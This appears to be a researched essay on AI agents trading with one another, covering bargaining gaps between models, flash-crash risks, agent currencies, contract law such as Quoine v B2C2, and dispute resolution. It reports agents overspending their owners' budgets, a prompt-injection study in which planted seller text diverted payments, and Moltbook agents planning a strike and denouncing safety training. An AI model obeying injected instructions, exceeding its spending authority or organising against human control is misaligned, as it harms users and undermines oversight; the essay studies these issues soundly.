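An agent that takes the first offer does its customer no harm if all the offers are equally good. But a restaurant that sells mostly to such agents gains more from replying quickly than from cutting its prices, and walk-in customers pay those prices too. The simulation doesn't test this effect on walk-in customers, because neither the agents nor the businesses adapted to earlier sales.

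Trade among agents can also affect human wages. When an agent hires another agent to design a logo, a human designer may lose the job or have to match the agent's price, even if she never deals with an agent. Tomašev and colleagues count this displacement among the main dangers of a permeable agent economy.

### Demand for computing and electricity

Agents also compete with people for the computing power and electricity they use while trading. Tomašev and colleagues expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which personal assistants bargain constantly because each owner wants the best deal. More bargaining takes more computing, and some of it may be wasted. Suppose two agents would split $100 evenly, but each can win an extra $5 from the other by spending $1 more on computing. If both spend the dollar, their gains cancel out and each still gets $50, but the owners have spent $2 between them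 and a data centre has used more power.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest a more favourable interpretation, in which the extra energy goes into finding out what people want and reaching agreement. This is plausible when agents use further rounds to find a better arrangement, for example by learning that one traveller cares about the beach and the other about the bus, but not when the rounds only move money from one owner to the other.

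The extra demand can raise household electricity bills. If generating capacity near the data centre is short, more expensive power stations have to run, and the wholesale price rises for every buyer in the region. Suppliers then pass on some of the increase to households. Over several years, higher prices attract new power stations, which limits the effect. Similarly, a university laboratory that rents processors would pay more while chips are scarce.

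The trade that outsiders can count is far too small to do this. By filtered counts, x402 payments have totalled roughly $50 million since May 2025. Even if sellers had spent all of it on electricity in a single year, at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, they would have drawn about 57 megawatts on average, a small fraction of a large power station's output. Sub-agents working inside firms don't appear in those counts and may use much more electricity. Total power use by data centres isn't a good guide either, because it includes training models and answering people's questions.

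### Owners of strong and weak agents

If one agent bargains better than another, its owner gains at the other owner's expense. Anthropic measured this with real belongings in Project Deal, the classified-ads market among its staff. *Project Deal* (2026) reports that in December 2025, Claude interviewed each of the 69 participants for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. For one week, the agents posted listings and haggled on the company's Slack without consulting their owners.

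Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. People exchanged goods based on only one run, which was all-Opus and produced the 186 deals Anthropic reported. The evidence on the gap between the models comes mainly from the mixed runs.

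| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of an item that each model sold in one mixed run | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Price received as seller, all four runs | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer, all four runs | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
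| Satisfaction with deals, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The median item cost $12, so two or three dollars is a substantial gap. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. The price difference only moves money from one colleague to another, but a missed deal may leave both sides worse off. Anthropic cautions that the agents chose their own deals. If Opus was better at finding good opportunities, the estimates overstate its effect on price.

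People with the weaker agent mostly didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's deals 4.05. Participants also saw their results from all four runs, without being told how the runs differed. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result, a split that could easily be chance. But with so few people, the survey could have missed a moderate preference for Opus. Customers in an ordinary market would find it even harder to notice a weaker agent, because they would have only one result and nothing to compare it with.

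Asking an agent to bargain hard didn't significantly raise selling prices either. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more to begin with, and the effect was no longer significant once Anthropic accounted for this. Agents running on a strong model still made mistakes. One bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps in simulated haggling over real electronics, vehicles and property. The seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale price, the buyer's agent had a budget, and the two had up to 30 rounds to agree. In the baseline, DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, played both sides. A weaker buyer paid 1 to 2 per cent more than in the baseline, and a weaker seller received 7 to 14 per cent less. Because the seller's costs stayed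 the same, its profit would fall by a larger percentage.

On these figures, a small trader with a cheap agent would lose more than a shopper with one. But the comparison rests on 39 negotiations, and the average price was about $1.4 million, so a few expensive properties probably dominate the result.

Some agents also broke their instructions by going over budget. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did so 11.8 per cent of the time as a buyer, compared with 1.7 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Several models with large budgets revealed them when the seller asked, then agreed to pay more than the retail price. Average discounts also shrank as budgets rose, and were nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest.

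Agents also differ in how easily a dishonest seller can fool them. In some business descriptions, Bansal and colleagues planted text that looked like instructions to the customer's agent. GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent all their payments to the dishonest business, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o had coped best with long lists of search results, so an agent's strength in one respect doesn't guarantee strength in another.

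Tomašev and colleagues fear that such gaps will compound, because richer people will buy better agents and grow richer from the deals those agents make. The gaps would narrow if the best models became cheap, or if extra capability stopped making much difference to a negotiation. All three experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show whether the gaps are already narrowing.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

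A failure among agents could also spread through financial markets. Tomašev and colleagues warn of something like the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examines records of individual trades in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. It also quotes the official report by staff of two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. Times below are in New York time.

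1. Trigger. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.
2. Absorption. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, took some of the contracts. But they keep their holdings small, and as a group they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the official report's finding that, by 2:45 p.m., longer-term sellers had sold about 30,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers had bought.
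3. Spread. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares and funds, which carried the fall into the stock market.
4. Churn. The high-frequency traders began passing the same contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they traded more than 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Such trades count towards volume, and the fund's program sold faster when volume rose.
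5. Collapse. The E-mini fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. By 2:45:28, the buy orders still waiting in the market came to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day.
6. Pause. At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and an auction then set a new opening price. Prices stabilised and soon began to recover.

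Many of the people affected did not trade futures. Some small investors had standing orders to sell a share if its price dropped to a certain level. The fall set off those orders when there were few buyers, and the five-second pause in futures trading didn't stop the sales. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

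Tomašev and colleagues say trading algorithms are thought to have triggered the crash. That description fits the fund's selling program better than the high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. In a May 2014 version of the study, they concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others.

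### Could the same happen with AI agents?

Some of the same conditions could arise among AI agents. An owner might tell an agent to sell something without setting a minimum price, much as the fund did. Agents can respond to one another faster than people can step in, and an agent that buys to resell can run out of money when many others rush to sell. The damage could again reach people who never chose to take part.

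The buyer of an E-mini futures contract can resell it within a second, but agents today mostly buy things like weather forecasts, which they use themselves, leaving nothing to sell off. Ling and colleagues also found almost no chains of trade on Base through which a failure could spread. Contagion would become more likely if agents started lending to one another or holding large amounts of credit that they expected to spend later.

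Two differences could make a crash among agents worse than the 2010 crash. Shares recovered quickly in 2010 because the companies behind them hadn't changed, which gave investors a reason to buy. A currency that only agents accept might have nothing of value behind it. Agents built on language models also act on text, so one false rumour or malicious instruction could mislead thousands of copies of the same model at once.

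The crash might also be harder to stop. The E-mini trades on a single exchange, whose safeguard could halt all trading in the contract. Agents can pay one another over several blockchains and card networks, and no single operator can pause payments on all of them.

### Insulation by a separate currency, conversion limits and pauses

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could pay one another in credits, a currency of their own, while regulators oversee the exchange of credits for dollars. If every user received the same number of credits, a rich person's agent would start with no more to spend than a poor person's. Tomašev and colleagues concede that a more capable agent might still bid more cleverly.

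A conversion limit slows an exit from such a currency. Suppose people and firms hold credits with a face value of $1 billion and can convert at most 2 per cent into dollars per day. If confidence collapses, they can convert no more than $20 million on the first day. If the limit stays at $20 million a day, a complete exit takes 50 days. If the limit is 2 per cent of the remaining credits, they can convert about $636 million in 50 days. In both cases, people have time to look for the fault and reverse fraudulent trades.

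The cap does not prevent losses inside the agent economy. If the credits lose half their value, holders lose $500 million that day, even though only $20 million can leave. Suppose a firm planned to pay its staff by converting $1 million in credits. If the cap applies equally to every holder, the firm can convert only $20,000 on the first day, and employees who never held credits may go unpaid because of the cap.

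A cap also cannot replace missing reserves. If the issuer holds only $600 million against the $1 billion in credits, it can pay $20 million a day at full value for 30 days, and then it has no money left to redeem the remaining $400 million. Holders who suspect this have a reason to convert early. If the issuer serves them in order of arrival, the fastest agents get their owners' money out and the owners of slow agents bear the loss. Giving every holder the same share of each day's quota would remove the advantage of speed, but the issuer would still be $400 million short.

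Holders can also get around the cap. Someone with $1 million in credits could sell the whole wallet to an outsider at a discount, or use it as security for a dollar loan. No credits pass through the official exchange, but the buyer or lender bears the risk. The cap doesn't limit the use of real resources either. If a data centre accepts credits as payment, agents can keep using electricity without converting any credits, and the household nearby still pays a higher bill.

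A tighter cap protects outsiders better in a crisis, but in normal times it also hinders more of the trade that would benefit them. A photographer who earns $5,000 in credits by selling pictures to agents could convert only $100 on the first day, so she might refuse to deal with agents.

Trading pauses interfere less with ordinary business because they apply only in an emergency. In the 2010 Flash Crash, some people were still willing to buy, and a five-second pause gave them time to enter orders. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. If an agent currency had lost its backing, a pause of any length would only postpone the fall.

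For agent markets, Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic systems that freeze a malfunctioning agent or hold a suspicious transaction, and pass the hardest cases to human experts. A freeze can itself cause damage. For example, an agent that has already paid for data may be unable to deliver the report it promised a customer. As with the ten marketplaces, a pause in one place does little if the same agents can keep trading in another.

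## Disputes over deals between agents, and who settles them

A commercial dispute between agents is a disagreement about a deal in which AI agents acted for both sides. It can concern whether the deal is valid, what its terms were, or whether each side kept to them. For example, a marketplace may freeze an agent that has already taken a customer's money for a report. If the customer wants a refund, someone has to decide whether the agent's owner owes one. The agents may exchange complaints, but only a principal can bring a claim, because an AI agent is not a legal person. In the table, "buyer" and "seller" mean the principals.

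| Dispute | Example | Who loses money | Who can complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-delivery | An agent pays $0.30 for a forecast and gets an empty file | The buyer | The buyer, against the seller |
| Mistaken price | An agent misplaces a decimal point and pays $30 for the same forecast | The buyer, or the seller if the price was too low | The side that made the mistake, which asks to undo the deal |
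| Act beyond authority | A user lets an agent spend $50 and it commits her to $80 | The user if the deal binds her, otherwise usually the seller | The user, against the agent's provider, or the seller, against the user |
| Disagreement over terms | One agent's messages assumed hourly updates, the other's a single forecast | Whichever side has to accept the other's version | Either side |

The $80 case depends on whether the deal binds the user. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* argues that courts can answer this by asking when a principal's earlier instructions and the agent's later actions together amount to consent, without deciding whether a machine has intentions. If the seller could see the $50 limit in a signed mandate, the user has a good case that she never agreed to pay $80, but if the limit was in a private instruction, the seller had no way of knowing it.

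The user can also lose the right to object to a deal after it is made. LexBlog's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) mentions ratification as one way agents could bind companies. Under this doctrine, a principal who learns of an unauthorised deal and accepts it takes on its obligations.

### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal decided a dispute over the price of a deal between two programs. Neither program was an AI agent. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone.

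Quoine also did about 98 per cent of the market-making (placing standing offers so that other people can always buy or sell) on its own exchange. Its market-making program took prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program. The program could no longer fetch these prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade Ether (ETH) for Bitcoin (BTC). Over the next six days, the supply of existing orders ran down.

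By 19 April, so few orders remained that the exchange's software wrongly calculated that two customers who had borrowed ETH, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, might be unable to repay their loans. It automatically placed orders to buy ETH for them at the best price available. B2C2's software normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange, but Boonen had programmed a fallback of 10 BTC per ETH so that it would always have a price. Because there were too few orders, the software offered ETH at the fallback price, and the exchange matched these offers with the forced purchases.

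The market price was about 0.04 BTC per ETH, but the two customers bought at 9.99999 or 10 BTC in 13 trades. They paid about 3,092.5 BTC for ETH worth roughly 12.4 BTC, which was more than they had, so their balances went negative. Quoine noticed the next day, cancelled the trades and took the BTC back from B2C2's account. B2C2 then sued Quoine.

Under Quoine's terms of use, a filled order was irreversible. Quoine had also posted a risk notice on its website saying it could cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that it had not given users enough notice to make this part of the contract. Quoine also argued that the trades were invalid because its customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew it. Under equity, a more flexible set of rules, a court can also set a contract aside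 if the other side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

Four of the five judges rejected this argument. In their view, the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not fail, which was a mistake about the circumstances of the trades. The customers had made no mistake about the terms, because both sides' programs had worked as intended.

The majority then asked whether B2C2 would have known of a mistake if there had been one. Nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades as they happened, so the judges considered what the programmer, Boonen, knew and intended. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input, and the judges reasoned that such a program does only what its programmer has told it to do. They asked whether Boonen, when he set the fallback price, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader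 would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They also considered anything he learned between writing the program and the trades, because otherwise someone could discover a mistake and leave the software running to exploit it.

The evidence favoured B2C2. Boonen had mainly wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. He had cut the fallback from "a very high number" to 50 BTC and then to 10, and he thought a trade at that price was unlikely. The next morning he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown", but the contracts already existed.

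Quoine wanted the court to consider what the traders would have agreed if they had met face to face. The majority called this "wholly artificial", because the traders had chosen to let programs deal for them and had not reserved a right to review the results. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract, with damages still to be fixed, but lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the BTC on trust for it.

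Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, agreed that there had been no mistake about a term, but he would have used equity to let Quoine undo the trades. He asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, and concluded that such a trader could only have thought a major error had occurred. Boonen's email showed that Boonen had thought so too. Mance objected that the majority's approach required a programmer either to foresee the particular mistake or to know that every trade at that price would be a mistake. Computers, he wrote, are "outworkers, not overlords", and people who use them don't accept the results of an obvious breakdown by doing so. He added that a court could refuse to reverse a trade if B2C2's software had already resold the coins to an innocent buyer.

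Under the majority's rule, traders can better predict whether their trades will hold, and exchanges have a reason to publish clear cancellation rules. But the rule also gave B2C2 a windfall of what Mance called "perhaps millions of dollars", although B2C2 had spotted the error by the next morning. Quoine's carelessness makes the windfall easier to accept, but Mance pointed out that the same thing could have happened without carelessness, for example if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

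### When nobody scripted the program

The majority's test applies to deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop as disputes arose, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". The main difficulty with an agent built on a language model is that nobody would have chosen the price. Boonen typed the number 10 into his code, whereas one company trains a language model, another may build the agent, a user gives it a task, and perhaps none of them ever thinks about the price it later accepts. The agent may also answer the same request differently each time, but making it repeat its answers exactly would not remove the main difficulty.

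Suppose a buyer's agent offers $1,200 for a data file that normally costs $12, and the seller's agent accepts at once. If no person on the seller's side had ever considered such an offer, nobody had the knowledge that the majority's test requires, so the buyer would lose even though the error was obvious. Low and Mik, two legal scholars whom the majority quoted, had similarly warned that if courts asked only what a party knew at the moment of contracting, anyone who traded through a program would be immune from the law of mistake. The majority's solution was to consider the programmer's knowledge, which doesn't help when no programmer made the choice.

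Parts of the test would still work. A seller who tells an agent to accept obviously mispriced offers has the intention that Boonen lacked, and so does a seller who notices the agent doing this and leaves it running. The case is harder if the agent's log records that the price looks like an error. If an employee had written that, a court would often treat the employer as knowing it, but text from a model may not count as anybody's knowledge. A court that looked for knowledge inside the model would also have difficulty finding out how it reached its output, which *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on Singapore's law of mistake, calls the black box problem.

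Mance's test is easier to apply to deals between agents, because a judge doesn't need to know why either program acted. It works well when a price is 100 or 250 times the market rate. But at 30 per cent above the market, a reasonable trader might see only a bad bargain, and the test would not help the buyer.

### Why contracts made by machines are binding

The Singapore judges accepted that two programs could form a contract without either owner knowing about it. American statutes provide for this directly, mainly through the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a template for state legislatures. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14, which Minnesota enacted as Minnesota Legislature's *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, lets two parties'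 electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms.

UETA defines an "electronic agent" as any automated means of acting or responding without a person's review, so the term covers much more than AI. The drafters gave the example of a carmaker whose computer automatically orders from a supplier's computer. They regarded such a program as a tool, and the user of a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw that AI might let programs learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left courts to adapt the definition.

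UETA settles whether two agents can make a contract, but leaves most of the disputes in the table to other law. For example, under Arizona's version of section 14, *44-7014. Automated transaction contracts*, ordinary substantive law determines a contract's terms.

One UETA rule may help buyers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that an individual may get out of a transaction if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, even if the error was the user's own. Companies can't remove this right by contract, which gives them a reason to add confirmation prompts and spending limits. The rule suits a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a website. It's less clear how it would apply between two agents, since no individual is there to see a prompt. The rule also covers only individuals, so it wouldn't help a company that buys data.

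The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, wrote an international counterpart, the Model Law on Automated Contracting. The UN Information Service (2024) announced its adoption in July and described it as covering AI and machine-to-machine transactions. In December, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on it without a vote (UN General Assembly, *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, 2024). Like UETA, the model law is a template that binds nobody until a legislature enacts it.

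The UNCITRAL text explicitly covers non-deterministic systems. Under article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract merely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes an automated action to a party using the procedure the two sides agreed on. If they agreed on none, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system to carry out such actions. A party can't escape attribution just because the outcome was unexpected.

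Article 8, which countries may leave out, limits when the other side can benefit from an agent's unexpected action. In the $1,200 example, the seller couldn't rely on the offer if the buyer could not reasonably have expected its agent to make it and the seller knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the buyer did not expect it.

This test concerns the parties, so it fits learning models better than a test of the programmer's state of mind. But article 8 doesn't specify when the seller must have known. If finding out the next morning is enough, the result is close to Mance's. If the seller has to know at the moment of the deal, a seller who leaves everything to an agent may again know nothing.

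### The gap in dispute rights

These rules may give a buyer a valid claim, but they don't provide a cheap way to pursue it. For ordinary purchases, banks and card companies handle complaints. As of May 2026, Tech Times found no equivalent for many agent purchases. Regulation E, the US rule on disputing erroneous electronic transfers, has no provision for an agent that disobeys its user or orders the wrong item. A consumer can authorise a payment by a "card, code, or other means", which might include delegating to an agent, so it's unclear whether a bank could treat the agent's mistake as authorised by the consumer.

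Payments in stablecoins, including those made through x402, fall outside the card networks' chargeback schemes. By July 2026, neither the Federal Trade Commission nor any state regulator had proposed rules on liability for agent purchases. That month, Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) said that the legal infrastructure for these deals had received far less attention than the technology.

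New consumer rules would solve only part of the problem. Regulation E protects only consumers, so even if regulators extended it to agents, a delivery company whose agent buys forecasts couldn't use it. Agent providers can also write terms that put all responsibility for a purchase on the user, though the Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts may find the most one-sided terms unconscionable.

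Some disputes would be hard to settle under any rules because nobody can reconstruct the deal. In *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) asks what happens when no one can explain what an agent agreed to, on whose authority or under which jurisdiction. The AAA is one of the backers of the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard for attaching legal terms to deals between agents. According to Trinsic's *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*, such deals typically lack verifiable terms, a clear jurisdiction and a means of recourse. The AAA provides arbitration, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as urgent. Agreed terms would help when two agents' messages imply different deals, but they wouldn't show whether a file arrived empty.

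### Ways of settling a dispute

| Method | Who decides | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card chargeback | The card issuer, under the network's rules | Non-delivery of ordinary purchases | Costs too much for tiny payments |
| Escrow released by code | A program both sides accepted beforehand | Results a program can check | Can't judge quality or recognise a mistake |
| Platform rules | The marketplace operator | Many similar complaints in one market | The operator may be at fault itself |
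| Human arbitration | An arbitrator the parties agreed to | Large or unusual disputes | Too slow and expensive for small claims |
| AI arbitration | A model, possibly with human review | Standard disputes on documents | Errors and bias could repeat across many cases |

In a chargeback, the buyer asks the bank that issued the card to reverse a payment, and the seller can contest this with evidence. AP2's signed mandates could serve as evidence for either side. But card processors charge a minimum of about $0.30 plus a percentage, according to Minghui Xu's *The Agent Economy: A Blockchain-Based Foundation for Autonomous AI Agents*, so a seller has little reason to accept a card for a payment of about 30 cents.

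Xu proposes escrow by smart contract, which is code that runs on a blockchain. The hiring agent deposits the payment in the contract. When the other agent finishes the work, it submits cryptographic proof, which the code checks before releasing the money. Xu describes the contract as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court system at once. Escrow would protect the buyer of a forecast better than x402, where the money moves before delivery.

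The code can check only what someone thought to specify. It can confirm that a forecast arrived on time and in the right format, but a careless forecast would also pass. Comparing the forecast with the next day's weather wouldn't show whether it was careless, because a competent forecast can be wrong. Code also enforces a mistaken price just as it would a correct one. Quoine's exchange settled all 13 trades automatically, and it took a person to notice that something had gone wrong.

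A marketplace operator can consider all the circumstances and reverse a payment quickly, but it needs clear authority to do so. A cancellation rule that users had properly accepted would have given Quoine a much stronger defence. Even then, Quoine would have been judging a dispute that its own failure had caused. Agents that trade on several marketplaces could face a different rule on each.

Human arbitrators can hear all four kinds of dispute, including those over what a message meant. Their authority comes from the parties' agreement, so the parties may first dispute whether an agent's acceptance of an arbitration clause bound its owner. *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce*, from the American Arbitration Association, notes that existing systems rely on identifying the participants and understanding their intent, which is harder when both participants are programs.

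AI arbitrators could lower the cost. The AAA and its international division have launched one for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, according to Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the AAA promotes AI for analysing documents and drafting proposed settlements, while human arbitrators make the final decision. It is unclear how much more automation the century-old federal arbitration law permits. If a person has to approve every award, arbitration will remain too expensive for very small claims.

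Akin also reports the promise that awards will be speedy, efficient and trustworthy. Speed is easy to measure, but trustworthiness needs several kinds of test. Researchers could test accuracy by comparing the system's awards with those experienced arbitrators had already made in the same cases. They could test consistency by running one case many times. They could test for bias by swapping the parties' names or the order of their submissions and checking whether the winner changed.

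Shopping agents in the Microsoft researchers' simulated market preferred the first offers they received, which is a reason to test in particular whether the order in which an AI arbitrator hears the parties affects its ruling. Dishonest sellers in that market hid instructions in their descriptions, and a party to a dispute could do the same in its evidence. An AI arbitrator may not share the shopping agents' faults, since it does a different job and may run on a better model.

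### A dispute over 30 cents

Suppose a delivery company's agent pays $0.30 through x402 for a forecast and gets an empty file. That is about the average x402 payment, which Tech Times put at under $0.31. The company has a good claim for breach of contract. But if an employee who costs $60 an hour spends ten minutes finding the log, the company has spent $10, more than 30 times what it could recover. It would still have to find out who owns the seller's wallet and which country's courts could hear the case. It makes more sense for the company to write off the 30 cents and block the seller, but the seller can then send an empty file to the next buyer.

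A fully automated process might make the claim worthwhile. If filing and reviewing a complaint cost the buyer one cent, the buyer would gain on average by complaining whenever the chance of a refund was above about 3.3 per cent. The seller would have to accept the process in advance, for example by leaving a deposit with the marketplace.

Going to court becomes practical when the same fault affects many purchases. Suppose a faulty update makes the seller's server send empty files for 2 million purchases, costing the buyers $600,000 in total. LexBlog predicts class actions over errors repeated across thousands or even millions of AI-driven transactions. In a class action, a few buyers sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, so one investigation can cover all their claims and the lawyers can take their fee from the total. Agents also make it easier for one buyer to suffer the same small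 loss many times. A company whose agents bought 100,000 of the empty files has lost $30,000 and might sue on its own.

A single case can cover all the buyers because the failures are identical. If every buyer paid the same posted price, proof that the update produced empty files would support all the claims. If the agents had haggled over each sale, the terms might differ and a court might have to examine the deals separately. Buyers would also need their own logs, because the public ledger doesn't record the files. The seller's terms might require individual arbitration and forbid group claims. If those terms were enforceable, most buyers would give up rather than claim alone, unless a regulator took on the case.

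## Labour disputes among AI agents

A labour dispute is about the terms on which work will continue, unlike the delivery company's complaint about an empty file, which concerns a completed deal. Human workers usually dispute pay, hours and dismissals. An AI agent has no rent to pay, but it can run short of computing credits, lose its stored memory, get fewer tasks than other agents, or be replaced by a newer model.

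An AI-only labour dispute is a conflict over the terms of work in which the party that assigns the work and the party that does it are both AI agents. It has to meet four conditions:

1. Agents on both sides. One agent assigns the work and has some say over the terms, and one or more others do it.
2. A demand about terms. The working agents want something the assigning agent could grant, such as more credits per task, a bigger share of the tasks, or notice before replacement.
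3. Leverage. The working agents can withhold their work, and this costs the assigning agent or its owner something.
4. Lasting commitment. The working agents keep refusing for a while, even though taking the next task would leave them better off that day.

The fourth condition separates a dispute from a price offer. An agent that needs 38 credits' worth of computing for a task and turns down anything under 40 is quoting a price. In a dispute, it turns down profitable tasks in the hope of better terms later. A malfunction doesn't meet the second condition, because no change in the terms would end it. An agent that rejects every task because of a faulty update would still do so at 400 credits.

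A protest against human owners fails the first condition, and so does a refusal that an agent makes on a person's behalf. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents that each work for a different employee, contains an example. Two employees, Alice and Carol, are avoiding their colleague Bob. In one run, Carol's agent says that it can do a shared task but won't claim it, and Bob's agent calls this "civil disobedience" in its reasoning. If Carol's agent is refusing because Carol doesn't want to work with Bob, the dispute is between two people.

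### The Moltbook strike and the unions

Moltbook is an online forum for AI agents, whose human users connect them to it. In early 2026, an agent called DialecticalBot was promoting Marxism there, and other agents began to discuss whether AI systems could strike. Scott Alexander's *Moltbook*, an account of the forum after its first weekend, describes their plan. An agent called ClaudeAlliance proposed a strike against API providers, the companies that sell access to AI models, rather than against the agents' own users. Agents would switch to open-source models for 24 hours, provisionally on 1 March. DialecticalBot and a third agent, DialecticClawd, offered to join.

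The plan fails the first condition because the providers are companies run by people. The agents also would not have withheld work, since they would have kept doing their users' tasks with a different model. That makes the plan a customer boycott, but the actual customer is the user, who pays the bill and can decide which model the agent runs on. Alexander added that the demands were too vague to bargain over.

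He also doubted that the agents could organise anything a month ahead, because the best of them could reliably handle only tasks that take a person a few hours. This doubt applies more to recruiting and keeping members than to the strike itself, since an agent with a scheduling tool needs only one stored reminder to switch models on a given date.

Alexander said that even a small strike would move him towards regarding Moltbook as "real" in an interesting sense, because talk on the forum would have changed something outside it. He wrote before 1 March, so his account can't show whether any of the three agents switched. The providers' sales figures wouldn't show it either, because the loss of three customers would be too small to distinguish from normal daily variation. An accidental outage had already encouraged the group, and another on the planned day could easily have been mistaken for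 a strike. The agents' logs would be better evidence if they showed that an agent switched because of the plan and not because its owner told it to.

Most agents on Moltbook were reluctant to call themselves workers, and one wrote a post entitled "Against The Labor Frame". Others used the language of unions without planning to stop work. A web page by the Moltbook Workers Union (2026), last updated on 31 January, lists ten "non-negotiables", which include one compliment per completed task and extra recognition for having to read Twitter. The union's more practical demands are for people to give 24 hours' notice before wiping an agent's conversation history, and for the forum to give reasons when it suspends an agent and to fix its faulty comments function. All of these are addressed to users or to the people who run Moltbook.

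Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Agents Represent Humans*, found a more militant example in an archive of about 1.1 million Moltbook posts and a similar number of comments, exported on 9 April. In a comment under a post that called safety training a "lobotomy", another agent declared the solidarity of the "CAP Union" (Collective of Autonomous Processors) and demanded the "Right to Idle and Token Parity". A right to idle and equal allowances of tokens, the units of text in which providers measure a model's use, would count as terms of work. But the post attacked human control, and the commenter named no employer and threatened no stoppage. Xu and colleagues found the example by searching for hostile language about humans, and they present such posts as a small set of outliers. These points hold whether agents or people wrote the posts.

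### Does overwork change what agents say?

Moltbook also inspired the best-known experiment on the subject. According to Infobae's *La sociedad necesita una reestructuración radical* (2026), some agents there had mentioned Marxism and received a lot of support. One explanation was that the models had picked up the politics of the academic texts in their training data. Jeremy Nguyen suggested another, that agents work a great deal and get nothing for it. He and his colleagues Andrew Hall, a political economist, and Alex Imas, an economist, decided to test this.

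Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, ran 3,680 sessions with three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They told each agent that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document according to a strict set of criteria. They varied four things independently:

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Workload | Quick acceptance with clear feedback, or five to six rounds of unexplained rejection |
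| Pay | Equal, unequal by performance, unequal by coin flip, or skewed towards a system operated by humans |
| Manager's manner | Respectful, or curt and hierarchical |
| Threat | None, or a warning that low performers might be "shut down and replaced" |

The researchers tested all 32 combinations. In the grinding version of the work, the manager rejected adequate summaries and said only that they still didn't fully meet the criteria. Afterwards, each agent rated from 1 to 7 how much it agreed with political statements about the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, unions, meritocracy and what companies owe to AI.

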